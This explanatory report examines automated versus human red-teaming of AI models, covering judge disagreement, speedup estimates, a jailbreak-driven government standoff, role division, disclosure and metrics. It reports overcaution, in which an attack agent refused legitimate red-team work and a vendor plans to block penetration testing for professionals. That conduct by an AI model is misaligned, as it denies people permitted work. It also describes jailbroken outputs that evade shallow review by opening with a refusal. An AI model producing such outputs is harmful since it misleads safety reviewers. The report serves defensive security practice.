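In the longest human tests, red-teamers have spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers and found only one high-risk vulnerability in the newest system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. By contrast, experts at the UK AI Security Institute have found weaknesses in some 2026 models within hours. The institute has also developed an automated method that succeeded against systems that had mostly withstood long human testing.

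The total hours spent on an attack mean little without knowing how many people took part and how skilled they were. One specialist working for a thousand hours and a thousand beginners working for one hour each produce the same total, but only the specialist has time to learn how a particular defence behaves. In the Gray Swan contest, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

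Contests show whether a target is running out of weaknesses. For every model in Gray Swan's contest, successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts and showed no sign of slowing by the end. A few increases came in bursts, when someone found a template that worked and similar attacks followed. NIST, whose AI centre worked on the study, calls such contests a unique way to assess security under pressure from attackers. Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026, which should provide human results on newer models.

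### Judging the harm

Automated attackers depend on a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded, and judges disagree. Franco had five judge models assess the same 6,840 answers, which a quicker scorer had flagged as harmful. GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0%. Franco also read a sample of the answers on which all five agreed. About a fifth began with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the harmful content, so a reviewer who read only the opening lines would have marked them as safe.

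Careful reading can settle cases like that. But only someone who knows the subject can judge whether a set of chemical or biological instructions would work, even with a larger panel of judges or a more persistent attacker.

Specialists can also use that knowledge while they attack. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, a November 2026 comparison of the instructions given to human and automated red-teamers, finds that people use judgement to turn context into attack strategies and move between attacking and evaluating. Automated systems need detailed instructions about methods and mostly use separate models for attacking and evaluating. A security expert can change direction on realising partway through that the assistant's exploit could never work, while an automated attacker will keep improving the exploit for as long as its judge rewards it.

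## How much time automation saves, and what experts still do

Automated testing can shorten a response only by the time that testing was taking. Suppose the coding assistant's team, working by hand, needs ten days to get from a report to a verified fix. It then adopts tools that write variants and run tests 20 times faster. With invented but plausible durations, the two responses compare like this:

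| Step | By hand | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the attack and rating its severity | 1 day | 1 day |
| Writing variants and running tests | 3 days | 0.15 days |
| Building the fix | 1 day | 1 day |
| Expert review of the results | 2 days | 2 days |
| Approval and release | 3 days | 3 days |
| Total | 10 days | 7.15 days |

The whole response becomes only 1.4 times faster. In general, if a step takes up a fraction *f* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the overall gain is

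$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Here *f* is 0.3, so even if the tools took no time, the gain would rise only to 1.43 times. If testing had taken eight of the ten days, the tools at their actual speed would have cut the response to 2.4 days, a gain of 4.2 times.

The sum changes again when the first fix fails. The team then needs another round of testing, building and review, which takes six days by hand and 3.15 days with the tools. If every fix has the same chance *q* of failing validation, the average response in days is

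$$T = 4 + \frac{R}{1-q},$$

where *R* is the length of one round and the 4 covers the steps that happen only once. If half of all fixes fail, the average is 16 days by hand and 10.3 with the tools. If the tools also produce a broader set of variants, so that only 20% of fixes fail, it drops to 7.9 days. But a tool that mostly writes near-copies of the seed attack can lead to worse fixes. If 70% of them failed, the average would be 14.5 days, and most of the saving would be gone.

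### What the published claims of speed measured

In 2024, Microsoft reported that PyRIT had cut the time for one red-teaming exercise on a Copilot system from weeks to hours. The red team picked one category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies. The reported time doesn't include fixing failures or testing the fixes, and Microsoft didn't explain how it estimated "weeks". Few teams would write several thousand prompts by hand, so Microsoft may be comparing PyRIT with work that nobody would have done.

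In their paper "From Weeks to Hours", Dheekonda and colleagues report that testing Llama Scout with Dreadnode's agent took about three hours, from the first instruction to the finished report. The "weeks" in the title are their estimate of how long operators spend assembling attacks and scoring methods from existing software, and nobody ran the same assessment that way for comparison. Based on their company's own work, they add that a comprehensive assessment takes days even with the agent.

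One of the tools they describe as laborious is PyRIT, which Dheekonda helped to create. Both claims can be true, because Microsoft timed only the running of an exercise, while Dreadnode also counts the preparation. Still, a tool that had cut weeks to hours in 2024 was part of the slow method two years later, so the size of the saving depends heavily on whether preparation time is counted.

The time saved also depends on whether the total includes reviewing the results. Dreadnode's software rated 232 findings as critical. If each took five minutes to read, a specialist would need about 19 hours, more than six times as long as the attacks took to run. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* warns that teams could mistake a dashboard full of such findings for security.

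OpenAI says that its rapid response loop for the Atlas browser should help it ship mitigations faster, but gives no durations. In its GPT-Red announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. This is the closest thing to a timed result, but it compares two releases and doesn't show how long OpenAI took to fix any particular attack. Google reports a 75% boost in synthetic data generation for Workspace, but that figure covers only the production of examples.

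None of these accounts compares how long it takes to reach a verified fix with and without automation. The most informative timings are in Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards. Training a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, evaluating it took one to two hours, and releasing it could take days. Training the classifier 20 times faster would have shortened the whole process by only about half an hour.

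### Where the 18 days went

The US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 18 days. During that time Anthropic compared Fable 5 with weaker models and trained a new classifier, and CAISI tested the safeguards. Anthropic published no dates for these steps, but journalists have dated much of the negotiation.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. At the speeds Anthropic reported in 2025, training and evaluating a classifier would have taken 90 to 160 minutes, not counting the time to release it. Even a team with its variants ready could hardly have met the deadline with a tested fix.

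Automated tools could have produced Anthropic's baseline comparison sooner, since software can send one task to eight other models in an afternoon. But Anthropic had already told officials on June 12, without persuading them, that other models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. The company's senior technical staff were in Washington by June 14, and by June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts consider that impossible, and no amount of testing would have met the demand.

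The last days were spent waiting for government approval. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. On June 27, the day after that decision, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that other agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to return but that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had yet to agree. Those two may have been running their own tests, so the final three days may not have been only paperwork.

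Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks' work was meant "to ensure alignment across the US Government", in a post quoted by Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. This suggests that getting agencies to agree was a separate part of the work. Anthropic and the government also had to settle terms. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, and a better classifier could not have settled any of these.

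The public record doesn't show exactly when Anthropic received Amazon's report, when it began and finished the new classifier, how many versions failed, or when CAISI ran its tests. It also doesn't show whether officials were ever waiting for the classifier, which matters most for estimating how much time faster work could have saved. If officials refused to move until they had tested the classifier, each day saved in building it could have brought the models back a day earlier. But building it faster would have saved nothing if it was ready while the talks continued.

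The impasse and the late approvals suggest that people caused more of the delay than testing did, though the record is too thin to show how many of the 18 days were due to each. Several changes proposed since then also deal with waiting. Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor its main channels 24 hours a day for jailbreak reports, and has promised to share new safeguards with the government so that officials can test them independently. CNAS wants a standing process so that officials know in advance who reproduces an attack and who rates it. Anthropic and OpenAI have pressed the administration to replace case-by-case reviews of new models with a fixed procedure.

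### Replacing experts or extending them

OpenAI argues for automating more of the work. In the GPT-Red announcement, the company calls current red-teaming a bottleneck because people need a long time to design and run each exercise, which slows developers in finding new failures and building safeguards against them. It also says that GPT-Red can write enough varied attacks to train a model, which people can't, and that each generation of models can then help make the next one more robust.

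This is an argument for replacing people at one task, producing attacks in large numbers. OpenAI says it will expand automated testing alongside human and third-party red-teaming.

Microsoft's red team argues that tools extend what experts can do. When it announced its PyRIT software, the team wrote that manual probing is often needed to find blind spots, and that the security professional always controls the strategy. PyRIT points to areas of possible risk, which the professional then explores. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a major shift at Microsoft from fully manual probing to red-teaming supported by automation. They value repeated testing partly because it shows how often a failure occurs.

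In a shorter account of the same lessons, Microsoft says people are still needed to prioritise risks, design attacks on whole systems and assess subtle harms. Someone who knows chemistry has to judge whether dangerous instructions would work, and someone who knows a less widely spoken language and its culture has to judge what a reply would mean to its speakers. Microsoft also wants people to assess the psychological effects of talking to an AI system.

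CSET considers automation useful when a red-teaming exercise has a clear scope, but thinks organisations will probably still need subject experts because what counts as a harm is often subjective. Generating variants of a known attack has a clearer scope than most red-teaming, since the incident report already supplies the technique and an example of the failure. Automating much of that step is therefore consistent with CSET's argument.

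The Microsoft and CSET accounts date from 2024 and early 2025, before GPT-Red, and their doubts about whether software can attack skilfully are now somewhat less convincing. Their point about judging harm has held up better, since leading models used as judges still disagreed widely in 2026 about which answers were harmful. If automated judges came to match subject experts on the answers that matter in an incident, much of the remaining case for human review would disappear.

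Dheekonda and colleagues say their agent changes where people apply their judgement rather than replacing them, even though their company, Dreadnode, sells automation. In Help Net Security's article, Dheekonda adds that skilled people still do better at long chains of subtle reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and new kinds of attack with little history. This is an experienced practitioner's opinion, not a measured result.

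Automating attacks may even increase the demand for experts. If a tool cuts the work needed for each test by 95%, a team may run 20 times as many tests and have far more results to assess. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards, although software already generated much of the training data for its classifiers.

### Who does what

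For the coding assistant, a workable division of labour would be:

| Stage | Software | People | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Acknowledges it and looks for duplicates | Ask the reporter for missing details | On-call responder opens the incident |
| Reproduction | Reruns the attack and records the versions | Check that the reply is the one reported | On-call engineer |
| Severity rating | Runs the same task on other models | Judge what an attacker would gain | Incident lead, advised by a subject expert |
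| Variant generation | Writes, runs and sorts variants | List the attack families and write the ones the tool can't | Red-team lead ends the search |
| Mitigation | Trains classifiers and drafts filters | Choose which layer to change | Engineering lead |
| Validation | Runs the attack tests and harmless requests | Read the successes and a sample of the failures | Test lead, who had no part in building the fix |
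| Release | Sends the fix to a small share of traffic first, and can reverse it | Watch complaints and refusals | Head of product safety approves the fix |
| Review | Assembles the timeline | Work out what went wrong | Incident lead |

The approver should be one named person who answers for the consequences if the fix fails. It shouldn't be the engineer who built the fix, because that engineer has a stake in its success. If a failure could kill people, a subject expert should also have to agree. The approver needs a deputy too, because waiting overnight for a signature can lose more time than the tools saved.

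Within limits agreed beforehand, an on-call engineer should be able to temporarily switch on a pattern filter or disable a tool without asking for approval, since someone can reverse either change in minutes.

A small operator won't employ a chemist or an exploit developer, but before an incident it can arrange for outside specialists to be available within a few hours and agree on confidentiality terms with them. Help Net Security expects the valued skill to shift from building test software to triage, or deciding which of several hundred automated findings pose a real risk to a particular product.

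### Attack models that refuse to attack

Some of the best models for writing attacks have strong safety training and refuse to write attacks involving sensitive subjects, including self-harm and biological weapons. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that Dreadnode's agent sometimes refused legitimate red-teaming work because its underlying model classified the operator's goal as harmful. Because of these refusals, Dreadnode used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as both attacker and judge in its test of Llama Scout.

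The same problem affects cybersecurity. Anthropic's list of what Fable 5 should block includes penetration testing, red-teaming and exploit development. Anthropic acknowledges that these are part of security professionals' daily work, but intends to block them until it can better limit access to only those people it knows to be legitimate.

Refusals by the generator can distort test results, because they are likely to be most common in the subjects where a successful attack would do the most harm. Suppose the generator refuses 30 of 100 requests for variants, and 7 of the 70 attacks it writes succeed. The success rate is 10%, but a team that counts the refusals as failed attacks will report 7%. If the generator refuses every request in a category, the report may show no successful attacks there only because none were tried.

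A team should therefore choose its attack model before an incident, obtain any special permission it needs and test the model on each sensitive subject. The team also needs a backup model from another supplier. When Fable 5 went offline in June, automated work stopped partway through for developers who relied on it, and a response team could lose its attack model in the same way.

### Keeping attack models and their output secure

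An attack model with its refusals removed is also useful to criminals, so its developer has to control who can use it. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys, so that the public gets more robust models without access to GPT-Red's attacking skill.

Most operators will use public tools, which are less of a concern to keep secure. Dheekonda argues that the techniques in Dreadnode's agent were already public, and that the agent changes how easily and widely people can use them. That is a fair point about the techniques, but it doesn't apply to an operator's own results. An attacker could use the coding assistant's 90 working variants until the fix goes live, and the variants may keep working on other companies' products after that. Dreadnode's platform can export successful attacks as files for training safer models, and a thief could use the same files to attack.

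The team should keep such files in encrypted storage, give access to named people and record each download. The attacker model should run in an isolated environment that can reach only the systems under test. If an outside company supplies the tool, the contract should specify who keeps the successful attacks and for how long.

The people who monitor the service also need to know which accounts belong to the test. Automated red-teaming looks much like an automated attack, and Help Net Security notes that tools for detecting it are underdeveloped. Without a list of test accounts, they might suspend the red team's accounts in the middle of an incident, or mistake a real intruder for a member of the team.

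### Telling the affected developers

A team that tests its variants on other companies' models may find weaknesses it can't fix. Someone then has to tell those companies before the team publishes anything. OpenAI did this with the flaws GPT-Red found in the office vending machine. Dreadnode published word-for-word outputs from Llama Scout, including malicious code and instructions for making dangerous chemicals, without first coordinating with Meta. Dheekonda said the work was meant for awareness and research, and had not checked whether later versions of the model fixed the weaknesses.

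Meta excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability disclosure programme, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, so Dreadnode would have had no obvious channel for reporting one. Dreadnode could still have contacted Meta directly and left out the most dangerous outputs.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, with a limited period of secrecy while the companies work on fixes. Parts of this already exist. The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement that lets members share information about jailbreaks. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends vulnerability reports to the CERT Coordination Center. The tool is at an early stage and depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

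Automated red-teaming can produce too many findings to report one by one. A developer that receives 232 separate findings has to work out which of them share a cause, and the team sending them is better placed to do that. One report for each weakness, with a few confirmed examples and the measured success rate, would be far more useful. The team should send working attack text only through a secure channel.

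### What to log

To learn whether automation helped, a team has to record when each step began and ended, starting with the arrival of the report. These measures cover most of what it needs:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first protection | From the report to the first temporary mitigation on every route | How long the attack worked unhindered |
| Time to verified fix | From the report until the fix has passed its tests and is live | Whether the whole response got faster |
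| Waiting time | From the end of one step to the start of the next | Delays that no testing tool can shorten |
| Specialist hours | Time experts spend attacking and reviewing | Whether the tool saved expert work or created more |
| Confirmed share | Automated findings that a person upheld, divided by those reviewed | Whether the extra findings are worth reading |
| Rounds | Number of fixes tested before one passed | Whether better variants led to better fixes |
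| Reopened incidents | Share of fixes that a related attack defeats within 90 days | Whether speed came at the expense of quality |

The log should also contain the number of variants in each family, the generator's refusals, the version of every model and the cost of running them. Teams need to count incidents that are still open, because averaging only the finished ones leaves out the slowest responses and makes the tool look better than it is.

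Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the clearinghouse publish the time to a fix for each model, which would let outsiders compare companies. But a company could improve its time by calling a narrow patch a fix. Publishing the share of reopened incidents as well would make such patches harder to hide.

A simple comparison of last year with this year can mislead, because the model, the staff and the mix of reports will all have changed. A team that receives enough low-severity reports could assign them at random to its old process or the new tool, with the same approver for both. It shouldn't do this with severe reports, which need the best available response.

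Even then, a modest gain is hard to detect in the total time. Suppose a typical response takes ten days and about two thirds take between 4.5 and 22 days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold speedup, the team would need roughly 90 incidents with the tool and another 90 without it. A twentyfold speedup in writing and testing variants would be obvious after a handful of incidents, if the team timed that step separately.
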